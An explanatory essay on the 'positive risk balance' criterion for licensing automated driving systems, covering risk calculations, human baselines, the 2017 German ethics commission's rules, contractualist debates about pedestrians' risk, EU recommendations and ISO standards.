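# Positive risk balance: must an autonomous AI system do less harm than the people it replaces?

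## What a positive risk balance is

A positive risk balance is the condition that an automated system may be put into use only if it is expected to cause less harm than people do in the same work. The phrase comes from automated driving, where a German ethics commission made it a licensing principle in 2017, and carmakers, standards bodies and regulators have worked with it since. The same comparison applies to software that diagnoses illness, or to an AI agent that handles a company's invoices, if we know how much harm doctors and clerks cause.

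Most of the vocabulary comes from driving. An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. Engineers compare it with a human baseline, which is measured or modelled human performance. Writers differ slightly on how safe the system must be. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, want the automated vehicle's risk to be lower than that of a state-of-the-art human-driven one. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, ask only that it be "no less safe". Crash statistics could hardly detect the difference between these two standards, so the choice between them matters much less than how one adds up the harm.

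### Adding up the harm

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That definition comes from ISO Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, and Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, note that "harm" there covers injury to health and damage to property or the environment. For a system that can go wrong in several ways, the risk is a sum:

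R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Each p is the expected number of times an outcome occurs per unit of exposure, and each s is the severity of that outcome. Exposure is the amount of activity, such as kilometres driven, patients treated or tasks done. The risk balance is positive when the machine's R is lower than the human R, with both calculated using the same severities and unit of exposure.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that people cause 10 minor injuries and 1 serious one per million kilometres, while the machine causes 4 minor injuries and 1.2 serious ones. A minor injury counts as 1, and whoever does the sum decides how much a serious injury counts.

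| One serious injury counts as | Human total | Machine total | Risk balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minor injuries | 20 | 16 | positive |
| 20 minor injuries | 30 | 28 | positive |
| 30 minor injuries | 40 | 40 | level |
| 50 minor injuries | 60 | 64 | negative |

Neither driver changes from row to row. The verdict still flips, at a weight of 30.

The same inequality can also be stated as a requirement that the risks a system avoids exceed the risks it causes. Kauffmann, Fahrenkrog and colleagues (2022), a group of BMW engineers, list this as an objective in *Positive risk balance*. In the example, the machine avoids six minor injuries and adds 0.2 serious injuries, so it meets this objective only if a serious injury counts for less than thirty minor ones. This version makes it harder to overlook that a machine with a better total may still hurt people whom a human driver would have spared.

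### Which harms, weights, exposure and humans

The example counts only injuries. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, observe that people typically state the criterion even more narrowly, in terms of deaths. Koopman and Wagner would add major injuries, minor injuries and perhaps property damage. Deaths are rare, at about one per 74 million miles on American roads by the figure Koopman and Widen use, so a new fleet that has driven a few million miles provides almost no evidence about them, while minor injuries accumulate quickly. Using the common harms to estimate the rare ones would be misleading in the example, where minor injuries fall by 60% but serious injuries rise.

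There is no agreed way to weight harms of different severity. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, found no standardised way to compare severity levels and assumed that each level is ten times worse than the one below it. A factor of ten is convenient, and it puts the machine clearly ahead in the example, but no engineering fact shows that it is the right factor.

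Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, thinks the search for better weights is a mistake. In his essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* he argues that any single weighted number lets one group's safety concerns override another's, and he would set a separate threshold for each concern. If the threshold for serious injuries were the human level, the invented machine would fail whatever the weights. A drawback is that a regulator would have to reject a machine that eliminated minor injuries if serious ones rose by one percent.

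The unit of exposure can decide the result. Aviation counts accidents per flight, because most of them happen at take-off or landing. Junietz and colleagues put the rate at about one fatal accident per ten million flights. For somebody who flies twice a year, the risk is roughly a tenth of the yearly risk of motorway driving, and for somebody who flies twenty times, the two risks are of the same order. Road statistics use distance, but Koopman objects that harm per head of population matters more, since cheap automated rides may lead people to travel further. With a weight of 20, the invented machine does 28 points of harm per million kilometres, compared with 30 for human drivers. If people responded by travelling a tenth further, the total would rise to 30.8, slightly more harm than before, even though the machine does less harm per kilometre.

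National averages for human drivers mix sober drivers with drunk ones, new cars with old ones and motorways with icy lanes. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the type of road alone makes about a fivefold difference to deaths per mile. The human baseline therefore has to match the machine's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. According to the law firm Sidley, a draft United Nations regulation requires manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users the system will meet.

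Matching the human baseline to the system's domain can leave out crashes that the system would have prevented. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore count all the collisions the system could influence, whoever was at fault, including some outside its domain. For example, if a motorway system never exceeds 130 kilometres per hour, a human crash at 180 is outside its domain, but they count it because the system would have prevented it by not driving that fast.

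Whether the balance is positive depends on the car as well as its driver. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet of automated vehicles with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same cars would be safer still if people drove them. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the braking offsets the harm the computer driver adds. The fleet's balance is positive compared with average traffic but negative compared with people driving the same new cars. The second comparison is the better test of the automation itself.

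Even a well-matched baseline is an estimate. Kauffmann and colleagues calculated that passenger cars on German motorways travelled 591 million kilometres per fatal collision in 2015 and 782 million in 2019, so two companies developing the same system in different years would face quite different targets. The BMW group proposes averaging five years and adding a margin of two standard deviations, which on their figures raises the target from about 706 million to about 850 million kilometres. They also want a further safety factor to cover what engineers do not know about their own design.

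### Comparisons and absolute limits

Positive risk balance is a risk acceptance criterion, a stated rule for deciding that a system's remaining risk is low enough. Some of these criteria compare a system with something that already exists, while others set a limit that applies whatever the alternative. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, found positive risk balance listed with three older criteria in ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards that arise when a function works as built but is inadequate for the situation. Junietz and colleagues trace those older criteria to the railway standard EN 50126.

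The principle closest to a positive risk balance is GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. If the existing system is a human driver, GAMAB becomes more or less a positive risk balance. Junietz and colleagues make this substitution when they take manual driving on German motorways as their reference. But GAMAB requires a reference system whose remaining risk people currently accept. Van Veen, a railway safety consultant, notes in *Is it safe enough?* (2014) that European rules for changes to the rail network likewise assume the present situation is safe. That is plausible for trains, but about 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and it is debatable whether the public accepts that number or merely puts up with it.

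Under the minimum endogenous mortality rule, no single technical system may add more to anybody's risk of death than one twentieth of the death rate at around age ten, when the rate is lowest. Using recent German figures, Junietz and colleagues calculate a limit of about 2.5 deaths per million people per year. European rail law has a stricter-sounding number for equipment whose failure could directly cause a catastrophe. Van Veen cites a rate of one failure per billion operating hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous running, below which the law requires no further risk reduction.

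The "as low as reasonably practicable" principle doesn't fit neatly into either group. Risk above an upper level is unacceptable, and risk below a lower level requires no action. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be out of proportion to the benefit. The railway standard did not give values for the two levels, so Junietz and colleagues use figures from a consultancy. The upper level is roughly the yearly risk of dying on the road, about one in 10,000, and the lower level is roughly the yearly risk of a lightning strike, about one in 10 million.

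These rules can give very different results for the same machine. Suppose an automated car halves the yearly risk of death on the road, from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. Its risk balance is strongly positive, but its risk is twenty times the minimum endogenous mortality limit. A regulator who applied that limit would keep the more dangerous human drivers on the road. Requiring only a positive risk balance can be too lenient. It would allow a bad machine where people drive badly, and it would not require a manufacturer to make a cheap repair, as the "reasonably practicable" rule would.

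Vehicle engineers usually state their overall goal as the absence of unreasonable risk, which means that no remaining risk is one society would judge unacceptable. Nolte and colleagues call this a relative notion of safety because it allows some risk to remain, whereas in everyday speech "safe" tends to mean no danger at all. The definition does not specify what counts as unreasonable, so a risk acceptance criterion has to. Positive risk balance is one candidate, but engineers dispute whether it is sufficient on its own.

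### Necessary, sufficient, obligatory

People who argue about positive risk balance are often arguing about different claims. One is that a machine must not go into service without it. Another is that a machine that has it needs nothing else. A third is that once a machine has it, keeping it off the road is wrong. None of these claims follows from the others.

The German rule of 2017 states only a necessary condition for a licence, that the system is expected to do less harm than human driving. There is a serious case against even this condition. Junietz and colleagues note that each new generation of airliners began with a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already flying, but had the lowest rate within five to ten years. They conclude that a demand for statistical proof before launch would have blocked progress that saved lives. The analogy is imperfect, since crews still supervise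 the automation in an airliner, and the passengers who die in the early years are not the ones who benefit later. Koopman and Widen describe that exchange between present and future road users as ethically controversial. Still, the example shows that the result depends on the period over which harm is added up, which the formula does not specify, since a machine can have a negative balance in its first year and a positive one over twenty.

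Most safety engineers think it is not enough for an automated system to be "safer than a human". Koopman and Widen call a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient, and quote researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians, who gain nothing from the technology, are worse off. Anyone deciding whether to accept the vehicle has to either justify giving up the 900 lives saved or explain to pedestrians why more of them will die. The public may also demand more than a positive balance. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate a car four to five times as safe as a human driver but would broadly accept only one a hundred times as safe.

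The strongest claim about a positive risk balance is that it creates a duty to deploy. Koopman and Widen attribute a version of this claim to a 2017 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which they read as saying that any measurable fall in deaths is a reason to deploy sooner. Once a system passes every threshold, Koopman himself sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect, but this only permits deployment. A positive balance means that the system does less harm than people do as they drive now. A duty to deploy would require a comparison with the best available alternative, which might be emergency braking in every human-driven car, or bus travel.

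## The German ethics commission's rule of 2017

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) made a positive risk balance a condition for licensing automated cars. Germany's transport minister appointed its fourteen members, who first met in September 2016 and published their report in June 2017. The chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other members came from universities, the car industry and public life, and included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research, an auxiliary bishop, the president of the national automobile club, the chairman of the consumer federation and a former federal prosecutor. Their brief was to develop ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving, and they concentrated on cars that can do all the driving, either in defined conditions or everywhere.

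The commission drew up twenty rules. Under Rule 2, licensing an automated system cannot be justified unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". "Promises" implies a forecast, so an authority has to judge the balance of risks before the cars have driven far enough to prove it. Rule 3 makes the state responsible for licensing and monitoring the systems. It also accepts risks that no available technology can remove, as long as the balance is "fundamentally positive", so a fatal crash is not in itself a reason to keep automated cars off the road.

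The commission said almost nothing about how to measure the balance of risks. In a later chapter on liability, the members wrote that automated driving functions must be statistically safer than human drivers. They asked how much safer the functions would have to be for society to accept them, and what methods would give reliable confidence in the answer, but they answered neither question. The rules also don't specify which human drivers to compare with, or how many minor injuries weigh as much as a death. Two regulators could therefore apply Rule 2 to the same car in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

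The commission was cautious about what should follow from a positive balance. According to Rule 6, more highly automated driving "may be socially and ethically mandated" if it can reduce harm, but a law requiring people to use fully automated transport would be ethically questionable. The commission wrote that there is "no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". It held that freedom of action includes the freedom not to use a technology, and that a general gain in safety could not justify compulsion on its own.

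That position is easy to defend while automated cars are rare. But if the risk balance is strongly positive, anyone who insists on driving puts other people, as well as themselves, in greater danger. In *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, the philosopher Santoni de Sio (2021) makes a similar point about devices that stop cars from speeding. He notes that even John Stuart Mill, a founder of political liberalism, would limit a freedom when using it directly harms others.

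### Totals and the ban on offsetting lives

A risk balance measures total harm, so it can improve even if some people end up worse off. Rule 9 seems to forbid such trade-offs. In an unavoidable accident, a car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. Nobody may offset victims against one another, and the people who generate the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". But the same rule allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

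The commission explained the ban by citing a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of the Aviation Security Act. The provision would have allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. According to the commission's summary, the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because doing so would degrade those sacrificed to mere instruments. The passengers in such a case are specific people, and the order to fire would almost certainly kill them.

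The members argued that a programmer is in a different position, because someone who writes a car's software does so long before any crash and cannot know whom the car will hit. An instruction to prefer damaged property to injuries, injuries to deaths, and fewer victims to more could lower the risk for everybody on the road. If it lowers each person's risk "in equal measure", it was also in the interest of the people it later kills, because their risk was lower too before the crash. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and everyone has an interest in reducing the overall risk of infection.

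The condition "in equal measure" is hard to meet, even for programming. Suppose a car out of control must hit either one pedestrian or a group of three, and its software is instructed always to hit the one. People who usually walk with their families benefit from that instruction, but someone who always walks alone is never in the group it spares and may be worse off than if the car chose at random. Vaccination has the same problem once doctors can tell who will react badly, which is why they exempt people with known severe allergies.

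The commission refused to infer from this argument that a car could sacrifice one person to save several, and it classified any killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong, without exception. But it wrote that if several people are already in imminent danger, it would seem reasonable to choose the course in which the fewest people would die. The commission admitted that it had not reached a consensus on this and called for further study.

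The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a car in an emergency does what it was programmed to do. An instruction that was acceptable when the programmer wrote it will one day steer a car at one person to avoid hitting several. The most promising approach is to distinguish people who were already in danger from those who were not. A car whose brakes have failed would be allowed to take the least deadly path available, but not to mount the pavement and kill somebody who had nothing to do with the traffic. This works for clear cases but doesn't help much with a lone cyclist in the next lane, who may or may not count as already in danger depending on how broadly one defines it.

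### From programming to licensing

All of this concerns how a car should behave in a crash. The commission did not explicitly say whether the vaccination argument also applies to a licensing authority's decision whether to allow the cars on the road.

Much of this reasoning also applies to licensing. The authority knows even less than the programmer about who will die, and licensing a car does not target anyone. Refusing the licence is not neutral either, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. The hijacked airliner is therefore a poor model for licensing. The commission also explained how a licence can be right even though each death remains a wrong. Its example was an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. The death is a wrong, but fitting airbags is still permissible, and the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected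 of it to minimise the danger.

The condition of equal measure is harder to transfer. Road users fall into groups that an authority can identify in advance, such as car passengers, cyclists and pedestrians. If tests show that a machine protects its passengers but endangers pedestrians, the authority cannot tell pedestrians that the licence is in everybody's interest, even though it cannot know which individuals will be harmed.

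Neither Rule 2 nor Rule 3 contains such a condition. The closest is Rule 5, under which cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, but this is an aim for designers rather than a measurable limit. As Rules 2 and 3 are worded, an authority could license a fleet that killed fewer people in total but more pedestrians. Whether that would be right is one form of a question about risk that moral philosophers have debated for two decades.

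### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

The argument takes place within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right only if people could justify it to everyone it affects, by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's complaint counts separately, and complaints do not add up, so no number of mild headaches outweighs one death. Contractualism therefore fits well with the ban on offsetting lives. But Fried (2015) points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that no real-world conduct is certain beforehand to harm anyone, so contractualists have to decide how strong a complaint about a mere risk is.

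Some of them assess complaints *ex ante*, before anybody knows the outcome, so that a one-in-a-thousand risk of death counts as a thousandth of a death. Others assess them *ex post*, counting a foreseeable death in full even though nobody yet knows who will die. The German commission reasons *ex ante* in its vaccination argument, but its insistence that every killing remains a wrong is closer to the *ex post* view.

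*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) is the best-known defence of the *ex ante* view. It also relies on a vaccination case, which *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out before attacking it. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. A riskier vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. An *ex post* contractualist has to choose the paralysing vaccine, because about a thousand children would die under the riskier one, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg.

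Frick argues for the riskier vaccine by considering one child at a time. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a girl, Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The paralysing vaccine gives her 8 for certain. The riskier one gives her a 0.999 chance of full health, which is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, so a doctor who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same calculation applies to each of the other 999,999 children, and the doctor can truthfully tell every family afterwards that the choice was in their child's best interest. More generally, if one option gives every person better prospects than any alternative, one should choose it. By this reasoning, a car that lowers everybody's risk should be licensed, and licensing it is in everybody's interest, including that of the people it later kills.

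Rüger objects that this makes too much depend on what people happen to know. Suppose a vaccine cures 999,000 of the children but is certain to fail for the thousand who have a particular gene. If doctors know which children have the gene, Frick rejects the vaccine because it offers those children nothing. If the laboratory then loses its records, each child again has a 99.9% chance of being cured, and Frick's principle permits the vaccine, although the same thousand children will die.

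In another of Rüger's examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. A bystander must choose whether the villain fires one shot that kills Zeta, whose box has weaker glass, or 25 shots that permanently disfigure the others. Disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see Zeta, contractualists of both kinds save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak box. Each hostage's prospects are then worth about 9.62 if the villain kills the hostage in the weak box and 9.52 if he disfigures the rest, so an *ex ante* contractualist must let him kill. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make that right.

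The objection is relevant to the commission's argument, which also relies on nobody being able to identify the victims, but crash data improve every year. If an authority's ignorance justifies a licence, the authority seems to have a reason not to look too closely. Frick can partly answer this. He allows doctors to act without knowing who has the gene when finding out would be unreasonably expensive, which implies that they must find out when it is cheap. By the same standard, an authority that could easily check whether a car endangers pedestrians would have to do so before appealing to everybody's interest.

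### The pedestrian who is worse off

Imagine a country where ten million people travel only by car and ten million only on foot. A new fleet of automated cars would change the number of deaths each year as follows.

| | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with automated cars | Change in each person's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car passengers | 1,000 | 500 | down 50 in a million |
| Pedestrians | 300 | 350 | up 5 in a million |
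| Everyone | 1,300 | 850 | |

The risk balance is clearly positive, so the fleet satisfies Rule 2, but it fails the condition of equal measure. Frick's argument from Ann does not support the fleet either, because it applies only if everybody's prospects improve, and pedestrians' prospects get worse.

An *ex ante* contractualist would then look for the strongest individual complaint. A pedestrian can object to 5 in a million of extra risk. If the authority refuses the licence, a passenger can object to losing a risk reduction ten times as large. The passenger's complaint is stronger, so the fleet gets its licence. However, this test does not always favour the option that saves more lives. If a fleet lowered the risk to each of 100 million passengers by 1 in a million and raised the risk to each of a million pedestrians by 20 in a million, it would save 80 lives on balance, but an *ex ante*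 contractualist would reject it.

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) takes from earlier work the nearest case in the literature for the *ex post* view. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris, so about ten such injuries are expected among them. An *ex post* contractualist compares one such injury with one traveller's loss of air travel and, at first sight, has to ban flying. Most philosophers find this absurd, and the case is a standard argument against the view.

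Automated cars differ from aircraft here because people also die if the cars are kept off the road. The pedestrian whom an automated car would kill and the passenger whom a human driver would kill both stand to lose their lives, so their complaints are equally strong. Contractualists disagree about how to settle such ties. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, mentions flipping a coin, treating either choice as permissible, and using some further tiebreaker. Zameska also argues that a person who certainly exists has priority over one who may not exist, even if the expected loss is the same. This priority would not break the tie between the pedestrian and the passenger, because both certainly exist.

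One possible solution is partial aggregation, a theory on which many serious harms can together outweigh another serious harm but trivial harms never can. Francis, who objects to both the usual *ex ante* and *ex post* views, uses this theory. On it, the 500 passengers saved would outweigh the 50 extra pedestrians killed, but no number of shorter commutes would. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, draws a similar conclusion from the law of accidents. He thinks that only gains of comparable value can justify a significant risk of devastating injury. Saving passengers' lives meets that standard when the risk is to pedestrians' lives, but convenience does not.

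So none of these theories gives the pedestrian a straightforward veto over automated cars. The pedestrian has a much better objection to this particular car, because its manufacturer could have built it differently. In the simulations of *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), an automated vehicle that took 7.5 to 8.7% more risk on itself could cut the risk to other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. These are simulated risks, not counts of deaths, but if deaths in the invented country followed the same pattern, passenger deaths might rise by 8% to 540 and pedestrian deaths fall by 17% to about 290. The total would fall to 830, and both groups would still be safer than they are with human drivers. Each passenger's risk of death would rise by 4 in a million, while each pedestrian's would fall by 6 in a million. An *ex ante* contractualist would require the change, and so would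 anyone who simply counted deaths.

The example exaggerates the conflict, since most people both walk and ride. If all twenty million did both equally, everybody's yearly risk would fall from 65 to 42.5 in a million even with the original car, and nobody would have a complaint *ex ante*. Only people who seldom or never ride have one. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) says that a developer must ensure that pedestrians in the area where a robotaxi works do not bear its risks without getting any benefit from it.

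The *ex ante* view also affects what society owes a pedestrian after a crash. Endörfer describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to falling debris. If only the *ex ante* complaint counts, Jeb is owed compensation only for the risk, which was one in a million. Suppose the proper payment for an arm is a million euros. The airlines could then pay one euro in advance to each of the ten million people under the flight paths and owe Jeb nothing more. Paying a million euros to each of the ten people injured would cost them the same. Endörfer calls the first arrangement callous and counts it against the *ex ante* view. Even if one prefers that view for deciding on a licence, it seems a poor guide to what victims should receive.

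### A condition for every group of road users

European ministers and officials took up the German commission's questions soon after it reported. In 2019 the European Commission set up an independent group of fourteen experts, chaired by the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, with Santoni de Sio as rapporteur. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), contains twenty recommendations, and the first amounts to a stricter Rule 2. Under it, automated vehicles should reduce physical harm, or at least not increase it, compared with a suitable benchmark from conventional driving. No category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, should face greater risk than under that benchmark.

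Bonnefon and colleagues also did not allow cleaner air or less congestion to offset an increase in physical harm. They required every new model or update to pass separately, so that a manufacturer cannot use a good average to hide a dangerous model. They wanted the car compared with people driving in the same conditions with the same safety equipment.

The fleet in the table would fail this test because pedestrian deaths rise from 300 to 350. If nobody could improve the cars, applying the test would result in 450 more deaths a year, even if the increase among pedestrians were far smaller. The test is stricter than anything the *ex ante* or *ex post* contractualist would ask for, and it is hard to defend as an absolute rule. It is easier to defend as a way of forcing a redesign when one is available with little disadvantage to passengers.

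The experts had such redesigns in mind when they suggested comparing each group's share of deaths with its share of the hours people spend on the road. If cyclists die disproportionately often, policymakers could require cars to slow down near them and give them more room, as long as total harm to other users does not rise above its present level. Santoni de Sio stresses that the aim is to make vulnerable people as safe as others, not safer. The group did not prescribe whom a car should hit in a crash dilemma. By default, it would accept the outcome if the car had distributed risk properly throughout the approach and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

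All this would be hard to check. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that conclusive figures on injuries and deaths might take decades to collect. Their recommendation divides the data further, by type of road user and by software version, and a company may replace a version long before it has been involved in a fatal crash. They proposed recording near-collisions and testing separate functions such as traffic-light recognition, which would provide evidence sooner but show harm only indirectly. Even with these categories, pedestrians as a whole could become safer while wheelchair users became less safe, and following the first recommendation would reveal this only if somebody counted wheelchair users separately.

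### The German act of 2021

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, which took effect in July 2021, drew on the commission's report but turned only part of it into law. Under the act, a vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it must choose between human lives, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. These requirements follow the aim of reducing harm in Rule 2, the priority of life in Rule 7 and the ban on discrimination in Rule 9.

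The provision on accident avoidance contains no comparison with human drivers, so a manufacturer could satisfy it without anyone calculating a risk balance. Parliament also left out the general ban on offsetting victims against one another and did not require cars to save the greater number of people. The commission had failed to agree on a consistent position on that ban.

A 2022 decree added that if a self-driving car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people, it must not rank those people's protection below that of the occupants. A Mercedes representative had earlier said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The rule applies only when such a conflict arises, so a car could obey it every time and still raise pedestrians' yearly risk by driving a little too fast past rows of parked cars.

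## From ethical rule to engineering standard: ISO/TR 4804 and ISO/TS 5083

The German parliament left the comparison with human drivers out of its 2021 act, but engineers had already put it into their own guidance, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), a technical report better known as ISO/TR 4804. The road-vehicle committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, prepared the report mainly for automation levels 3 and 4. A level 3 car drives itself but may ask the person at the wheel to take over, while a level 4 car can manage without that person within its operational design domain.

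ISO offered methods for achieving a positive risk balance and avoiding unreasonable risk. Its definition of a positive risk balance is obscure, but ISO adds in a note that automated vehicles are expected to cause fewer crashes on average than drivers do. The ethics commission had written about harm, not crashes. Crashes are easier to count, but ISO's term covers anything from a damaged bumper to a death. A fleet with fewer but deadlier crashes would meet ISO's expectation and could still break the commission's Rule 2.

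ISO also distinguished between leading and lagging measures. Leading measures come from data that engineers assess before launch and indicate that the design is on course for a positive balance. ISO's example is a check that the designers followed the guidelines for the car's displays and controls. Lagging measures, such as crash statistics, confirm the balance once the cars are in use. An authority deciding on a licence has only the leading measures, and a check on display design is only indirect evidence about injuries.

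ISO's technical reports provide information but set no requirements. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. ISO wrote that a positive risk balance "can be considered" when a developer defines acceptance criteria under the automotive standard ISO 21448. This made it one option among several, whereas the commission had made it a condition for a licence.

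### Requirements and examples

In April 2025 ISO replaced ISO/TR 4804 with *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, and began withdrawing the older document on 29 April. The new document is a technical specification, which can contain requirements, and ISO lists their inclusion as one of the main changes. A passage in a standard is "normative" if anyone who claims to conform has to follow it, and "informative" if it only explains or illustrates. Conforming is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

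Clause 6.2 of the specification covers defining risk acceptance criteria. It has one part for objectives and one for requirements and recommendations, followed by five that ISO labels "example solution", including one called "Quantitative risk balance". All five start on the same page, whereas an informative annex of safety strategy examples runs to 25 pages, so most of the detail is in the annex.

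A developer has to meet a requirement, but an example shows only one way of doing so. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) note in *Risk Management Core* that the ISO 21448 clause on defining acceptance criteria is normative, so a developer must have some criterion. But a positive risk balance is only one of the criteria that Betschinske and colleagues found listed there, and a developer who chose minimum endogenous mortality instead could still conform. The same would be true of ISO/TS 5083 unless its requirements include a comparison with human drivers, and the title of an example isn't enough to show whether they do.

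The German commission's influence was more visible while ISO was still drafting the standard. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists, among the planned standard's aims, a pattern for safety cases based on the commission's recommendations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The phrase "positive risk balance" was in two headings of the 2020 report but is in none of the 2025 specification's headings.

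European law also leaves the choice to the developer. Salem and colleagues quote a 2022 EU regulation under which the manufacturer of an automated driving system defines the acceptance criteria, and they observe that nobody has specified what level of risk is reasonable for these systems. Many companies may well choose a positive risk balance anyway, since *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes it as a common choice. That paper measures risk by the average frequency of injuries and deaths, which is closer to the commission's idea of harm than a count of crashes is.

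### A procedure from drug assessment

Kauffmann and colleagues, the BMW engineers who calculated the distances driven between fatal collisions on German motorways, looked to other industries for a way to demonstrate a positive risk balance. They wanted a transparent procedure that combined numbers with judgement, could be used despite many unknowns and left out the monetary cost of accidents. Aviation was a poor match because pilots keep monitoring the autopilot. The international standard for medical devices takes money into account. Drug approval fitted best because regulators have to make decisions with limited data and doctors keep reporting side effects afterwards.

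The engineers adapted PrOACT-URL, a procedure from a research project funded by the European Medicines Agency. Its name comes from the initials of its eight steps.

| Step | What it involves for an automated car |
|---|---|
| Problem | Describe the system, where it works and which collisions it could influence |
| Objectives | Set the criteria, including that the system is safer than human drivers |
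| Alternatives | Describe traffic without the system |
| Consequences | Compare the system with human driving |
| Trade-offs | Weigh the good effects against the bad |
| Uncertainty | Report the doubts about data and models, and how far they reduce the balance |
| Risk tolerance | Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Linked decisions | Check the decision against earlier ones and consider the precedent |

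The manufacturer carries out the first six steps and hands the documents to the authority, which is responsible for the last two. The BMW group added a step, observing the cars after launch, so that the results can lead to improvements.

The group suggests that a committee of people from different departments of the company decide the trade-offs. This is a weak point because the committee may have to decide how many minor injuries to passengers outweigh one serious injury to a cyclist, and cyclists have no representative on it. Good documentation would at least let the authority repeat the calculation with other weights.

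The comparison with drugs also has limits. A drug company measures its product's effects on volunteers before launch, but a carmaker has hardly any injuries to count by then. Kauffmann and colleagues show that evidence would accumulate slowly even after launch. They imagine a manufacturer that sells 5,000 automated cars a year, each driving 5,000 kilometres a year on the motorway with the system on. If the cars crashed as often as people do, they would have about 280 collisions in five years, 33 of them with injuries. A fleet that was 20% safer would have about 26 injury collisions, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven. The fleet would have driven some 310 million kilometres in those five years, less than half the average distance between two fatal collisions on German motorways.

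### From concept to road

The BMW approach therefore relies on simulation before launch. *Implications of the positive risk balance on the development of automated driving* (2023) applies this approach to a hypothetical level 3 system that drives on German motorways at up to 130 kilometres per hour and cannot change lanes. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared until it stops in its lane. Stopping from top speed takes about 18 seconds and 330 metres.

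In the concept phase, the engineers use national crash and mileage statistics to set the target distance between collisions, including its safety margin. They also count lane-change crashes, which the system prevents by never changing lanes.

In the development phase, the engineers divide the target among the situations the car will meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target allows one crash per million kilometres and the engineers assign a fifth of it to cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane just ahead. The car may then have one cut-in crash per five million kilometres. If a cut-in happens every 50 kilometres, the car meets 100,000 of them over that distance and may crash in only one. The engineers regularly check such limits with simulations and probability models, and later with drives on test tracks and public roads.

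Before sign-off, they test whether the car meets these requirements and then simulate the overall balance. Recorded crashes are not enough for the simulation. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that a German database of reconstructed crashes covers only about five seconds of each one, and that an automated car would have approached at a different speed and distance. They prefer to draw starting conditions from statistical distributions and use a computer model of a human driver for comparison.

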